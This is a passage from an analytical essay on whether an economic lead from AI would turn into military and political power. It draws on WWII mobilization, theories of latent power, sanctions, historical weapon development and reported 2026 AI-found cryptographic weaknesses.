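| 1939 | 2.3 | 1% | 23% | 0.1 |
| 1940 | 2.4 | 2% | 40% | 0.1 |
| 1941 | 2.7 | 11% | 52% | 0.6 |
| 1942 | 3.0 | 32% | 63% | 1.5 |
| 1943 | 3.3 | 43% | 70% | 2.0 |

In 1940 the American economy was more than twice the size of Germany's, but Germany spent about eight times as much on its military. American military spending did not overtake Germany's until 1942.

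### How the United States mobilized

Mobilization began with small trial contracts called "educational orders." Congress started paying for them in the late 1930s so that firms could learn to make a weapon before the army needed it in bulk (Wanek, 2026, *Arsenal in Transition*). Winchester estimated that its order let it begin full production of the M1 rifle a year sooner. The War Department's six munitions arsenals could supply only a tenth of what an army of one million needed, so most of the rest would have to come from civilian industry.

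Converting civilian plants took longer than planners expected, largely because owners did not want to convert them. Carmakers sold 3.7 million cars in 1940 and saw defense contracts as a risk, since equipment for making tanks would be of little use after the war. In April 1941 they agreed to cut car production by about a fifth, starting in August. The government stopped car production only in early 1942, after Pearl Harbor. By July, about 95 percent of the industry was doing defense work.

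Factories also needed machine tools, the machines that cut and shape metal parts. According to Time's *1940, The First Year of War Economy*, toolmakers expanded their floor space by 30 percent in 1940, but by December they had a backlog of about a year's work at full capacity. Skilled craftsmen in small firms built these machines, and Time's *State of Business Bottlenecks* reported that a specialized tool could take up to two years to build.

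Officials then had to decide who got scarce steel, copper and aluminum. They first gave each contract a priority rating, but so many got the top rating that it soon meant little. In 1943 the War Production Board introduced the Controlled Materials Plan, which gave each military service and agency a fixed amount of each metal to divide among its contractors.

Historians have often credited this plan with the success of American war production, and Wanek thinks it probably prevented worse disruption. Landon-Lane and Rockoff (1996) argue in *The Paradox of Planning* that it came too late to matter much. Munitions production had already reached 86 percent of its wartime peak when the plan became compulsory in July 1943. They tested the monthly figures for sudden changes in trend and found that most kinds of production sped up in January 1942 and slowed around the end of 1943, with no general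 acceleration when the plan began. They think the earlier delay may simply have been the time needed to build and equip factories. Their evidence on timing is strong, but it cannot rule out that the plan prevented shortages later.

New workers also had to learn their jobs. Aircraft factories hired inexperienced people ahead of demand, and skilled workers spent much of 1942 training them, so output per worker was low at first. It rose quickly in 1943 and 1944, as new plants specialized in single models and made them in long runs. The economist Simon Kuznets estimated that even in early 1943, war industries were only about 75 percent as efficient as similar peacetime industries had been in 1939.

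Finally, the military had to train people to use the weapons. Overy notes that American forces needed considerable time before they could fight experienced enemies on equal terms. The armed forces grew almost as fast as munitions production after 1941:

| | 1940 | 1941 | 1942 | 1943 | 1944 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| American munitions output, in billions of 1943 dollars | 2.8 | 8.5 | 31.6 | 56.4 | 61.3 |
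| American armed forces, in millions | not given | 1.6 | 4.0 | 9.0 | 11.4 |

### How long it took

When Germany invaded Western Europe in May 1940, Roosevelt called for 50,000 aircraft a year. Critics called this a fantasy, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Roosevelt Builds the Arsenal*, but American factories made almost twice that number in 1944. Total munitions production came close to its peak in July 1943, 38 months after Roosevelt's call and 19 months after Pearl Harbor. The Allies invaded Normandy 11 months later, in June 1944.

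Munitions output rose 20-fold between 1940 and 1943, doubling about every eight months, while the whole economy grew by only about half. A country can therefore expand its arms production much faster than its economy, provided it has civilian factories and workers to convert. But conversion takes time, so a growth lead would help little in a war that ended within a year or so, because each side would fight mostly with what it had already built or ordered.

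The United States had that time because two oceans protected its factories, and Britain and the Soviet Union were doing most of the fighting. The Soviet Union had to mobilize while being invaded. It moved more than 2,500 major plants east, out of the German army's path, and shifted 44 percent of its output from civilian to military use in two years. It could do this partly because it had prepared for a decade. But because it started so early, many of the more than 25,000 combat aircraft its factories delivered between 1930 and 1940 were nearly obsolete by the time Germany attacked.

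### Destroying production and using it well

Production totals don't measure how much equipment reached the battlefield. In the CEPR collection, the historian Phillips Payson O'Brien argues that the Allies won mainly by destroying Axis equipment before it could fight. They sank the ships that carried raw materials, bombed factories and railways, and cut off fuel, which left German and Japanese pilots with less training. By 1943 the Axis was losing as many aircraft on the way to the front as in combat. Land battles destroyed much less equipment. O'Brien puts German tank losses at Kursk, one of the largest tank battles in history, at about 0.2 percent of annual output. He must mean output of all weapons, since 0.2 percent of the tanks Germany built that year would be only about 20.

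O'Brien also compares how each country divided its munitions spending. Aircraft and ships, with their weapons, made up 83 percent of the total in Japan, 74 percent in America and about 65 percent in Germany, but only a third in the Soviet Union. Harrison (2015), in *World War II*, accepts much of this argument but thinks O'Brien takes it too far. A count of equipment leaves out the 800,000 soldiers Germany lost at Stalingrad, and the Allies still needed infantry to occupy Germany. If the Soviet Union had lost, the war at sea and in the air would have been far harder to win.

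Overy puts more weight on organization and learning. By the end of 1941 the Soviet Union had lost two-thirds of its heavy industry, and more than five million of its soldiers had been killed or captured. It recovered because its factories kept producing, but also because the Red Army copied German tactics, improved its communications and freed its officers from close political control. *Victory Under Scrutiny*, a review in The Wilson Quarterly, objects that many of Overy's own examples point to the importance of Allied resources. The two explanations are compatible, since larger resources gave the Allies time to learn from defeats that might have forced a poorer country out of the war.

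Overy also doubts that new inventions decided the war. According to War Room's *With such overwhelming numbers, how could the Allies not win?*, he stresses aircraft, tanks and trucks and notes that Germany's rockets and jets did not change the outcome. His account supports the view that decisive advantage comes from industrial growth rather than from a superweapon. The atomic bomb is an exception, but it was ready only after Germany had surrendered and when Japan was already close to defeat.

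### Wars that the richer side lost

Kennedy's claim is about wars in which great powers use almost all their resources. The United States lost to much poorer opponents in Vietnam and Afghanistan, but it spent only a small share of its GDP on either war. The Congressional Research Service estimated in 2010 that the Second World War cost about 36 percent of American GDP in its most expensive year, compared with 2.3 percent for Vietnam and 0.7 percent for Afghanistan.

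North Vietnam and the Taliban were fighting to rule their own countries, while the United States could withdraw without endangering its survival. More production would not necessarily have helped. American aircraft dropped more than twice the tonnage of bombs on Indochina that they dropped in all of the Second World War. The United States also needed the South Vietnamese and Afghan governments to survive without its troops, and that required public support, which industrial output could not create.

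Growth could make a limited war easier to continue. If the American economy were ten times as large, an effort the size of the Vietnam War would take less than a quarter of a percent of GDP, and robots might replace many of the soldiers whose deaths turned voters against the war. The leading country could then fight for much longer, but it would still need someone to govern the country where it was fighting.

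### Shells, drones and ships today

Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 became a war of survival for Ukraine, but not for the richer countries that support it. The combined economy of NATO's members is more than 20 times the size of Russia's at market exchange rates. Yet NATO officials estimated in early 2024 that Russia was making about 3 million artillery shells a year, while the United States and Europe could make about 1.2 million for Ukraine.

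American shell production shows how slowly output can expand when most of the economy stays at peace. The United States made about 14,000 155-millimeter shells a month at the start of the war in Ukraine. The Army aimed for 100,000 a month by October 2025, but in mid-2025 it was making only about 40,000 and had moved the target to 2026. Output had grown less than threefold in over three years, compared with the 20-fold increase in munitions from 1940 to 1943. Shells need special forging equipment and explosives that few civilian firms make.

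Drone production could expand much faster because small workshops could assemble drones from commercial electronics. Ukraine's defense ministry bought about 1.5 million small attack drones in 2024 and planned to buy 4.5 million in 2025. But many of the motors, batteries and other parts came from China, so Ukraine's output depended partly on Chinese exports.

Shipbuilding capacity would favor China in a long war. Chinese yards build more than half of the world's commercial ships by tonnage, while American yards build about 0.1 percent. US naval intelligence estimated that China had more than 200 times America's shipbuilding capacity. This overstates the military gap, because a yard that builds cargo ships cannot easily build nuclear submarines, and the US Navy still has the larger fleet by tonnage. But the United States would have serious trouble replacing lost ships. From 1942 to 1944 it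 built about 15 major naval vessels for every one that Japan built, but today China has the larger shipbuilding industry to convert to military production.

The United States could therefore lead in AI and still be outproduced in a war that came before AI had expanded the country's factories. Wanek recommends preparing civilian manufacturers in advance, much as educational orders did. Members of a proposed Civil Reserve Manufacturing Network would switch to defense work in an emergency, but Wanek thinks the network's $131 million budget is far too small.

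### What automated factories would change

Automation would probably save the most time in training. Once one robot had learned to weld a hull, its maker could copy the skill to thousands of others, so experienced workers would not have to spend a year teaching beginners. Autonomous drones would not need pilots, although commanders would still have to learn how to use them. General-purpose robots could switch from making cars to making weapons more easily than the specialized machines of 1941, and they could build new machine tools around the clock.

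An automated economy could also devote more of its output to war. China in 1938 had to use most of its production to keep its people alive. Robots need electricity, repairs and replacement parts, but not food. If output per person rose 20-fold, a country could keep its people at their old standard of living with a twentieth of its output.

AI could use Leontief's tables to allocate steel more efficiently than the War Production Board did, but this might save less time if Landon-Lane and Rockoff are right that allocation was not the main cause of delay. Builders would still have to put up factories, and engineers would still have to test new weapons and redesign those that failed. An enemy could also bomb automated factories or cut off their raw materials, as the Allies did to factories in Germany and Japan.

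Automation would not make governments decide faster either. About 20 of the 38 months between Roosevelt's call and near-peak production passed before the government stopped the car industry from making cars. If robots had halved the remaining 18 months, the total would have fallen only to 29 months. This is only a rough guide, because firms were already building arms factories in 1940 and 1941, before car production stopped.

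Fast growth could even give a government a reason to delay rearmament. If its economy doubled every year, waiting a year would give it twice as many factories to convert and newer weapons to build in them. Until it converted them, though, it would have the world's largest economy but few weapons, as the United States did in 1940.

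## How national wealth becomes military and political power

A country with ten times its rival's output may have much less than ten times the power, because it can fail at any of the steps between the two. Its government must first gain control of some of the output through taxes, borrowing or orders to firms. It then has to turn that output into useful forces, which can be slow. The United States armed slowly after 1940 partly because it had to convert its factories. Commanders then have to use those forces well.

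### Latent power

The political scientist John Mearsheimer uses the term "latent power" for the resources a state could draw on to build its military. In *Wealth and Power*, a chapter of his 2001 book *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics*, he says latent power depends mainly on wealth and population. The relevant wealth is "mobilizable" wealth, the part a government could spend on its forces. Britain and Russia had similar total output for much of the 19th century, but Russian peasants ate much of what they grew. That left Russia little to spend on weapons and railways, and it lost the Crimean War, the Russo-Japanese War and the First World War.

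A government may also choose not to turn its wealth into military power. Between 1840 and 1860 Britain had close to 70 percent of the industrial wealth of Europe's great powers, which Mearsheimer measures by iron and steel production and energy use. France, the next richest, never had more than 16 percent. Yet Britain spent a smaller share of its wealth on defense than any of its rivals, and they never formed a coalition against it. Mearsheimer thinks a huge army would have been little use to Britain, because the army would have struggled to cross the Channel and the sea already protected the country from invasion.

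A poorer country can make up for some of its disadvantage by spending a larger share of its output on its military. A follower that spent 70 percent, as Germany did in 1943, could match the military spending of a leader that spent 2 percent and had an economy 35 times as large. No country could easily keep that up in peacetime, but even at 10 percent, the follower could match a leader with an economy five times as large.

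### Why the United States became a great power late

The United States was the richest country in the world by 1885 but still a minor military and diplomatic power. Zakaria, in *From Wealth to Power* (1998), attributes this delay to a weak federal government. He argues that leaders can use only the part of a nation's wealth that the state can extract. After the Civil War, Congress dominated the president, and state and local governments together collected much more revenue than the federal government, according to a review published by FEE, a free-market think tank.

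Zakaria examined 54 opportunities to expand American influence abroad between 1865 and 1908. The United States passed up most of the 22 that came before 1889. Presidents often wanted to act but could not. In 1870, for example, the Senate rejected Ulysses Grant's treaty to annex the Dominican Republic. Power later shifted from the states to the federal government and from Congress to the president. In 1898 the United States annexed Hawaii and defeated Spain, which gave up the Philippines and Puerto Rico.

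Mearsheimer argues instead that the United States kept a small army because it could dominate its neighbors without a large one, and because the European powers were busy guarding against each other across an ocean. The country was also expanding throughout this period, but westward across the continent. The Civil War supports his view, since the Union had about a million soldiers in 1865, which shows that the government could draw heavily on the country's resources in an emergency. In *Realism and America's Rise*, Lynn-Jones finds Zakaria persuasive that American leaders sought a larger role when they saw their country's power increase, but is less convinced by his case against defensive realism, the theory that states expand mainly when they feel threatened.

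If Zakaria is right, the government of a country that led in AI might be unable to use the new wealth until it gained the authority to tax or direct the companies that produced it, which took the United States decades. If Mearsheimer is right, a rich country with small forces could arm as soon as it saw a reason to, so rivals should not take much comfort from its low military spending.

### Beckley's measure of surplus resources

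The political scientist Michael Beckley argues in *The Power of Nations* (2018) that total output makes poor, populous countries look stronger than they are, because they must use so much of it to feed, police and protect their people. He tries to measure what a country has left after these costs. Few countries have good records of them, so he multiplies GDP by GDP per person instead. If two countries have equal output but one has four times as many people, the less populous one gets four times the score.

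Beckley compared pairs of rivals in which one country had more total resources and the other had more left over, including Britain and China in the 19th century and Germany and Russia before 1917. His measure of net resources also predicted the outcomes of wars and disputes involving great powers over the past 200 years more accurately than GDP and other measures of total resources did. When he substituted it for the usual measures in recent studies from leading journals, it fitted the data better in most of them.

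This is good evidence that output per person matters, but weaker evidence that surplus is the reason. Countries with high output per person also tend to have better weapons, better-educated soldiers and governments that are better at collecting taxes. The formula is also rough. The Lowy Institute's *Economic capability 2035* (2026) uses it for forecasts but gives the result a weight of less than 1 percent in the institute's power index.

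### Britain and China around 1840

The Opium War is a hard case for any measure based on total output. Maddison puts Britain's output in 1840 at $53 billion in 1990 prices, or about $1,990 for each of its 27 million people. For China he gives $600 per person in both 1820 and 1850, and his population figures for those years suggest about 400 million people in 1840. That makes China's output about $240 billion. The scores are then:

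Britain: $53.2 billion × $1,990 ≈ 106 trillion

China: $240 billion × $600 = 144 trillion

The same calculation for later years shows how quickly the balance changed.

| | China's total output as a multiple of Britain's | China's score on Beckley's measure as a multiple of Britain's |
|---|---|---|
| 1840 | 4.5 | 1.4 |
| 1850 | 3.9 | 1.0 |
| 1860 | 2.4 | 0.5 |

Beckley's measure comes much closer than total output to explaining the outcome of the Opium Wars, but on these figures it still puts China ahead during the first. It clearly favors Britain only by 1860, when the second war ended. Subtracting basic needs directly from total output gives a similar result. If each person needed $500 worth of goods a year, Britain and China would each have had about $40 billion left in 1840.

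The Chinese figures may be too uncertain to settle the matter. Deng and O'Brien (2016), in *China's GDP Per Capita from the Han Dynasty to Communist Times*, point out that Maddison uses $600 for every date from 1300 to 1850, and argue that the records needed for a real estimate do not exist. Because Beckley's formula squares output per person, it magnifies any error. Using $515 instead of $600 for China in 1840 would give the two countries equal scores.

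Britain's advantage is much clearer in government revenue. The British government collected three to four times the Qing government's recorded revenue, although China's economy was about 4.5 times as large, so Britain collected very roughly 15 times as large a share of its output. The ratio is imprecise because Maddison's output figures adjust for price differences and the revenue figures do not, but it fits Zakaria's argument. Even if the two countries had the same surplus, the Qing government could spend much less of it.

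### When machines produce the surplus

If machines did nearly all the work, most of a country's output could be surplus, and Beckley's formula would no longer measure that surplus well. Suppose two countries each produce $30 trillion a year, one with 350 million people and the other with 1.4 billion, and each person needs $10,000 worth of goods a year. The smaller country has $26.5 trillion left and the larger has $16 trillion, so the smaller has about 1.7 times the surplus. If automation raised both countries' output 20-fold and needs stayed the same, their surpluses would be almost equal, at $596.5 trillion and $586 trillion, but the formula would still give the smaller country four times the larger one's score.

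A large population would therefore be much less of a burden, which would help China in a contest with the United States. But people might not accept their old living standard while the economy grew 20-fold. If each person's consumption also rose 20-fold, the smaller country would again have 1.7 times the surplus. How much a government could spend on military and political power would then depend mostly on how much it had to share with its citizens, and an authoritarian government might share less.

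A small population would also be less of a handicap. Mearsheimer argues that countries such as Israel and Sweden cannot be great powers because they have too few people to raise large armies or produce great wealth. Robots could fight and work in place of people, so a small country with enough energy, chips and factories might become a much greater power than its population would otherwise allow.

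Governments could find it either easier or harder to extract the surplus. Income and payroll taxes supply more than four-fifths of American federal revenue, and much of that comes from wages. If wages fell as machines replaced workers, the government would have to tax the machines or their owners. Data centers and robot factories are hard to hide or move, and a few large companies might own most of them, which would make collection simple. But those companies would also have a lot of money to spend on resisting taxes.

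### How forces are used

A rich country can spend heavily on its forces and still lose a war. In *Military Power* (2004), Columbia University political scientist Stephen Biddle argues that how armies use their troops and weapons often matters more than how many they have or how advanced they are. He found that standard measures of material strength predicted the winners of 20th-century wars little better than a coin toss.

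Biddle's explanation is the "modern system", his term for the methods armies developed during the First World War to survive modern firepower. Attackers move in small groups, use cover and keep defenders' heads down with supporting fire. Defenders hide, spread out in depth and hold back reserves. These methods are difficult to learn, and armies that master them lose far fewer soldiers to the same weapons.

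He tests this on battles that turned out differently than numbers or technology would predict. In Operation Goodwood in July 1944, the British attacked German positions in Normandy with more than 1,000 tanks after one of the heaviest air bombardments of the war. The Germans had far fewer tanks but had prepared defenses several miles deep. The British tanks advanced in dense groups, often without enough infantry, and lost hundreds of vehicles without breaking through.

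Biddle also disputes the usual explanation for the one-sided victory over Iraq in 1991. Aschenbrenner uses that victory to show how much a lead in superintelligence could matter. Biddle argues that American technology was so effective partly because Iraqi units made serious mistakes, such as preparing their positions badly and posting too few lookouts, and that a more skillful opponent with the same weapons would have inflicted much heavier losses. If he is right, a follower with well-trained forces could be much harder to defeat than Iraq was.

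Strategy can also make up for weaker forces. Mearsheimer cites Napoleon's 1812 invasion of Russia, when 449,000 French troops faced 211,000 Russians at the front. The Russians retreated and burned what the French needed, and by January Napoleon had only 93,000 soldiers left to fight them.

These examples show that skill can overcome an advantage of two or three to one, but we cannot infer from them whether it could overcome fifty to one. The leader might also use AI to plan its operations, which could give it the advantage in skill as well as numbers.

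### Economic leverage

A rich country can also get its way without fighting. It can offer access to its market or threaten to close it, lend money, give aid, buy foreign companies, impose sanctions, or withhold goods that others need. Each method works only if the other country would lose a lot by refusing.

Aid works best when both countries already want the same thing. Britain paid subsidies to Russia at various points in the wars against Napoleon, and France later helped pay for railways that Russia needed to move troops against Germany. In both cases, Russia already saw the enemy as a threat.

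Loans and foreign property give their owners less control than they seem to, unless the owners can also use force. In 1875 Britain bought the Suez Canal Company shares held by Egypt's indebted ruler, and in 1882 it occupied the country. British soldiers left the canal in June 1956, and Egypt nationalized the company the next month.

Britain, France and Israel invaded Egypt in 1956, and the United States used financial pressure to make the British leave. Investors were selling the pound, and Britain's dollar reserves fell by $279 million in November. With the Suez Canal blocked, Britain also needed dollars to buy oil from the Americas. The United States refused to support a loan from the International Monetary Fund until Britain agreed to withdraw. Britain announced its withdrawal on December 3, and a week later the Fund approved $1.3 billion. Soviet threats and opposition at home also mattered,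 but the lack of dollars gave Britain very little time to resist.

China had less success with Australia. In 2020, after Australia called for an inquiry into the origins of Covid-19, China imposed tariffs or informal bans on Australian barley, wine, coal and other goods. Australia did not give in. It sold much of its barley and coal elsewhere, although its winemakers suffered badly. In 2021 it signed a defense pact with the United States and Britain. China did not restrict iron ore, Australia's most valuable export, because its own steelmakers depended on it. China lifted most of the restrictions in 2023 and 2024.

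China's economy was about 11 times the size of Australia's, while the American economy in 1956 was only about eight times the size of Britain's. Yet China got less compliance from Australia than the United States got from Britain. Britain needed dollars within weeks and could get enough of them only with American help, whereas Australia could find other customers and sold something China could not easily replace.

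Larger studies also suggest that economic pressure often fails. In *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* (2007), Gary Hufbauer and his colleagues judged sanctions at least partly successful in about a third of cases, and in about half of those with modest goals. In most cases, the country imposing sanctions had an economy more than ten times as large as its target's. The political scientist Robert Pape examined the 40 successes reported in an earlier edition and accepted only five, because force or the threat of it played a part in many of the others. Both counts may understate the power of sanctions, since a country that gives in to the threat of sanctions may never appear in the data.

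AI could strengthen some kinds of leverage and weaken others. If foreign hospitals, banks and factories ran on the leader's AI, the leader could cause enormous damage by switching it off, and the victims might have no time to find a replacement. Countries that feared this could use open-weight models instead, even if these were somewhat worse. Threatening to close its market would give the leader less leverage than it does today if robots made most of what the leader used to import. Its remaining imports might be mostly raw materials, which it would need as much as the sellers needed the money.

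### When a large lead would bring obedience

Other countries would be most likely to obey a country with a very large lead in output if they had no nuclear weapons and could not replace what the leader supplied. Complying would also have to harm them less than resisting. Britain could leave Egypt and remain an independent country, but a government told to give up power would have much less reason to comply. To enforce such a demand, the leader would probably need forces it could send to the country and keep there.

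Against nuclear-armed rivals, a leading country could usually expect to gain influence at most. It could win over its rivals' allies and trading partners with cheap goods, loans and access to its AI, as long as those countries had no equally good supplier. If they had one, or if the leading country's government could not direct its own companies, the lead might bring little except wealth.

The larger the lead, the smaller the share of output the leader's government needs to extract to outspend its rival. If the lead were a hundredfold, a government that extracted only 2 percent of output could do so. If the lead were only fourfold, a follower that spent 8 percent of its output on its military would match a leader that spent 2 percent.

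## Faster science as a source of military surprise

A leader might gain a military advantage before it was much richer than its rival, by inventing a weapon the rival could not counter. AI that did scientific research could make such inventions more common, perhaps years before automated factories had much effect on growth. But a discovery changes the military balance only after engineers turn it into working equipment and soldiers learn to use it, and AI would speed up some of those steps much more than others.

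### From a discovery to a weapon

To develop a new sensor for finding submarines, physicists first have to identify a trace that a submarine leaves in the water, and engineers then design an instrument to detect it. A workshop builds a prototype, and crews test it over real submarines in different seas and seasons. If it works, factories make hundreds of them and more crews train to use them. Commanders also need new doctrine, the standard methods by which forces fight, because a sensor is of little use if no ship or aircraft is ready to follow up on what it finds.

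| Step | What AI can speed up directly | What still depends on the physical world |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Theory, calculation, simulation | Experiments, instruments, samples |
| Design | Most of the work, if the physics is well understood | Measurements of new materials |
| Prototype | Instructions for machine tools | Parts, materials, workshops |
| Testing | Planning tests and analyzing results | Flights, firings, sea trials |
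| Production | Factory layout and scheduling | Factories, machines, raw materials |
| Training and doctrine | Simulators and war games | Exercises with real units, and commanders willing to change |

The slow steps limit how much AI can speed up the whole process. If the steps follow one another, and AI makes a fraction *p* of the work *s* times as fast, the whole process becomes this many times as fast:

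1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

When research and design take half the total time, doing both ten times as fast makes the whole process only 1.8 times as fast, and doing them instantly would double its speed.

Physical limits can also slow research. In their Forethought note, Davidson and Hadshar say some technologies might not advance faster until an industrial explosion has begun, because scientists would lack the equipment for enough experiments. Robots could build and run more laboratories, but they would be scarce at first.

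Software avoids most of these delays. A navy that developed better software for analyzing sonar recordings could install it on every ship that already had sonar. A leader's first surprises would therefore probably come from mathematics, cyberattacks and better software for existing weapons.

### Radar and the atomic bomb

Radar and the atomic bomb are the most famous cases of science changing a war. Both took years to have an effect, and rivals knew the basic science behind them.

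| Invention | Starting point | First major military effect | Time between them | What rivals had |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radar for air defense | A British team detects an aircraft, February 1935 | Battle of Britain, July 1940 | 5 years 5 months | Their own radar |
| Cavity magnetron | First working device, February 1940 | British aircraft hunt submarines with it, March 1943 | 3 years 1 month | Similar designs, and one captured device |
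| Atomic bomb | Discovery of fission, December 1938 | Hiroshima, August 1945 | 6 years 8 months | The published physics and their own research programs |

Heinrich Hertz showed in the 1880s that metal reflects radio waves, and in 1904 the German engineer Christian Hülsmeyer demonstrated a device that used them to detect ships, but he found no buyers. Several countries developed radar in the 1930s, including Germany, whose radar detected British bombers approaching its coast in December 1939. Britain's advantage in 1940 came more from the system around its radar than from the radar itself. The Royal Air Force began practicing for radar-guided interceptions in 1936, before it had the radar stations to guide them. By 1940 it had a chain of stations linked by telephone to control rooms, so it could send fighters to meet each raid instead of keeping them on constant patrol. The Germans saw the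 tall masts on the English coast and sent an airship to investigate in 1939, but its crew did not recognize the signals as radar.

The cavity magnetron was a more sudden advance. This tube produced powerful short radio waves, which let a small radar find a surfaced submarine at night. Japanese engineers had built a similar tube in 1939, and Soviet engineers published a design in 1940, but neither country made use of it comparable to Britain's. In February 1943 the Germans recovered a magnetron from a bomber shot down near Rotterdam. British aircraft began hunting submarines with magnetron radar the next month, and German submarines had no good warning receiver for it until the autumn, more than half a year after the Germans recovered the tube.

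The atomic bomb depended far more on industry. German chemists discovered fission and published their results in January 1939, and within months German, British, American and Soviet physicists knew that a bomb might be possible. The first controlled chain reaction came in December 1942, four years after the discovery. The United States then took two years and eight months to build the plants, make the uranium and plutonium, and finish the weapons. The plants at Oak Ridge and Hanford accounted for more than four-fifths of the project's cost of roughly $1.9 billion, while Los Alamos, where scientists designed the bombs, accounted for about 4 percent.

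If AI had done the first four years of research ten times as fast and nothing else had changed, the bomb would still have taken about three years. AI could probably have saved more time than this, since design work continued at Los Alamos during the later period, but the plants would still have been needed.

In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on fission, and wrote to Stalin that they must be working on a bomb. Soviet spies later obtained the American design, but the Soviet Union did not test a copy until 1949, largely because it had to find uranium and build reactors.

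### What automated research can do so far

AI already does part of the research at the leading AI companies. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, estimates how often the company's agents completed research tasks without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that the estimated success rate rose from 23 percent in March to 46 percent in October on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent on tasks of four to eight hours. OpenAI warned that researchers may have changed which tasks they gave to agents, so better models may not explain the whole increase.

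Success also varied greatly with the kind of work. Agents succeeded 79 percent of the time at watching training runs for problems, but only 25 percent at writing the code that runs finished models. These differences matter more in a long project. In a project of five tasks in a row, with nobody correcting the agents' mistakes, agents that succeeded at 46 percent of tasks would finish about 2 percent of projects, while agents that succeeded at 79 percent would finish 31 percent.

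The agents are already valuable under human supervision. In response to a hypothetical survey question, the median OpenAI researcher said they would give up 40 percent of the team's staff to keep them. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, outside evaluators Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) find that models' research abilities are becoming harder to measure.

All of this work happens on computers, but designs in the physical sciences still require laboratory work. AI models can generate designs for new proteins, for example, but people have to make the proteins and test them. If each design had an independent one-in-ten chance of working, a laboratory would need to test 29 designs to have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one that worked.

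### The cryptography discoveries of 2026

Mathematical discoveries don't require a laboratory, and some have immediate military value. Much encryption relies on mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly without a secret key. Someone who found a shortcut might be able to read secret messages or forge digital signatures.

In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described two new attacks that its researchers had found with Claude Mythos Preview. One significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed method for digital signatures. The other was an improved attack on a simplified version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected systems in use.

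On December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that in recent months, while testing unreleased models, researchers at each company had independently discovered flaws in some of the cryptographic methods that keep internet traffic secure. Because these flaws are mathematical, they had always existed. They do not affect the US government's post-quantum standards, which are newer methods that rely on different mathematics and are meant to resist quantum computers. The companies said there was no immediate threat to the public.

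They did not name the algorithms, and they are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. They told the US government first and consulted it closely about what to disclose and when. They have also restricted access to the findings and are adding safeguards to keep their models from helping anyone develop similar attacks.

The public first heard about the discoveries on December 2, when the National Security Agency (NSA) and two other US agencies said that AI companies had disclosed them. The agencies said the discoveries affected some cryptography in use but were not "an immediate and widespread threat". In a separate release that day, the NSA called them, together with quantum computing, "a significant threat" and urged the owners of the most sensitive government systems to switch to post-quantum methods faster. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre confirmed the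 next day that the discovery was new and valid. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that the British had learned of it from the Americans through classified channels.

Outsiders had little information. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes the head of the internet company Cloudflare as saying that his company had received a briefing but could not yet give all the details. In *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026), experts said there was no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption. A week of conflicting warnings rattled markets before the government and the companies coordinated their statements, according to *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026).

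Reuters reported on December 6 that the NSA had already made the companies stop their AI research on cryptography and had proposed rules for future work. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, Soghoian (2026) argues that stopping this research is unwise and would not work. He wants the government to brief independent cryptographers and let them speak publicly.

### How much surprise the discoveries could bring

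Anthropic and OpenAI were testing what their general-purpose models could do before releasing them, not developing weapons. A country could therefore gain a new way to spy on its rivals without a military program, and its government might not know until a company told it.

Such a discovery also skips most of the steps that delayed radar and the bomb. A government would still have to turn the mathematics into a practical attack, and the official assurances suggest that this had not happened on a large scale. It would then need to intercept messages and find the important ones, but it could start with messages it already had. The NSA warns that adversaries are collecting encrypted information now to decrypt later.

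Checking a result can take time too. According to *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), anyone can verify a complete attack like the one on HAWK by running the code for a few hours. A result that only speeds up an attack, like the one on AES, is much harder to check and often needs human experts.

Defense may be slower than attack. Anthropic and OpenAI moved up the date for switching their own systems from several years away to the first half of 2027, but many organizations will take longer. Some devices have cryptography built into hardware that is hard to update, so their owners may have to replace them.

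A government that learned of a weakness first could protect its own secrets and read its rivals' until they found out. Nobody has shown publicly that the United States did this. A public warning would be an odd way to protect such an advantage, since Russia and China could read it too. They had much more to go on than Flerov did in 1942, because they could learn from the warning that the weaknesses existed, that AI could find them, and which newer standards were safe.

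Two companies found weaknesses separately, which is evidence against a long monopoly. If models of a certain ability tend to find such weaknesses, a follower will probably find them when its own models become that good. The best Chinese open-weight models are only months behind in cybersecurity, though the unreleased models that made these discoveries may have been further ahead. But Anthropic and OpenAI hire from the same small field and use similar methods, so two laboratories in rival countries might not make such discoveries so close together. The companies also have not said whether they found the same weaknesses.

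### Why Ding and Dafoe expect slower change

Ding and DeepMind's Allan Dafoe argue in *Engines of Power* that general-purpose technologies rarely change warfare through one sudden invention. They expect such a technology to improve many parts of a military over decades, and to make the factories that supply it more productive. Militaries gain most when they can draw on strong civilian industry and skilled workers in the new technology.

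Their main case is electricity. Inventors had developed the dynamo by 1866 and the transformer by 1886. Armed forces came to use electricity in communications, fortifications, transport and weapons control, but it took many decades to spread through all their branches. Russia was the first country to use electronic countermeasures in combat, in 1904, yet it could not take full advantage of electricity because its electrical industry was weak. It took until 1930 for Russia to produce as much electricity per person as Britain had in 1910. Russia kept pace with Britain in adopting submarines, a much narrower technology, which suggests that its trouble with electricity was not just due to general backwardness.

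Ding and Dafoe also disagree with scholars who expect general-purpose technologies to spread quickly and narrow the gaps between militaries. They think a leader with a strong industrial base can stay ahead. Their theory implies that a sudden AI weapon is less likely, but that economic strength in AI could become a lasting military advantage, which supports part of the growth-dominance view.

The cryptography case fits one part of their theory well. American agencies learned of the weaknesses first because American companies had the best models. Britain heard through an alliance, and most other governments probably heard from the press. But they also expected delay, and the NSA was urging owners to change their systems within months of the discoveries.

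### Whether AI could produce a "wonder weapon"

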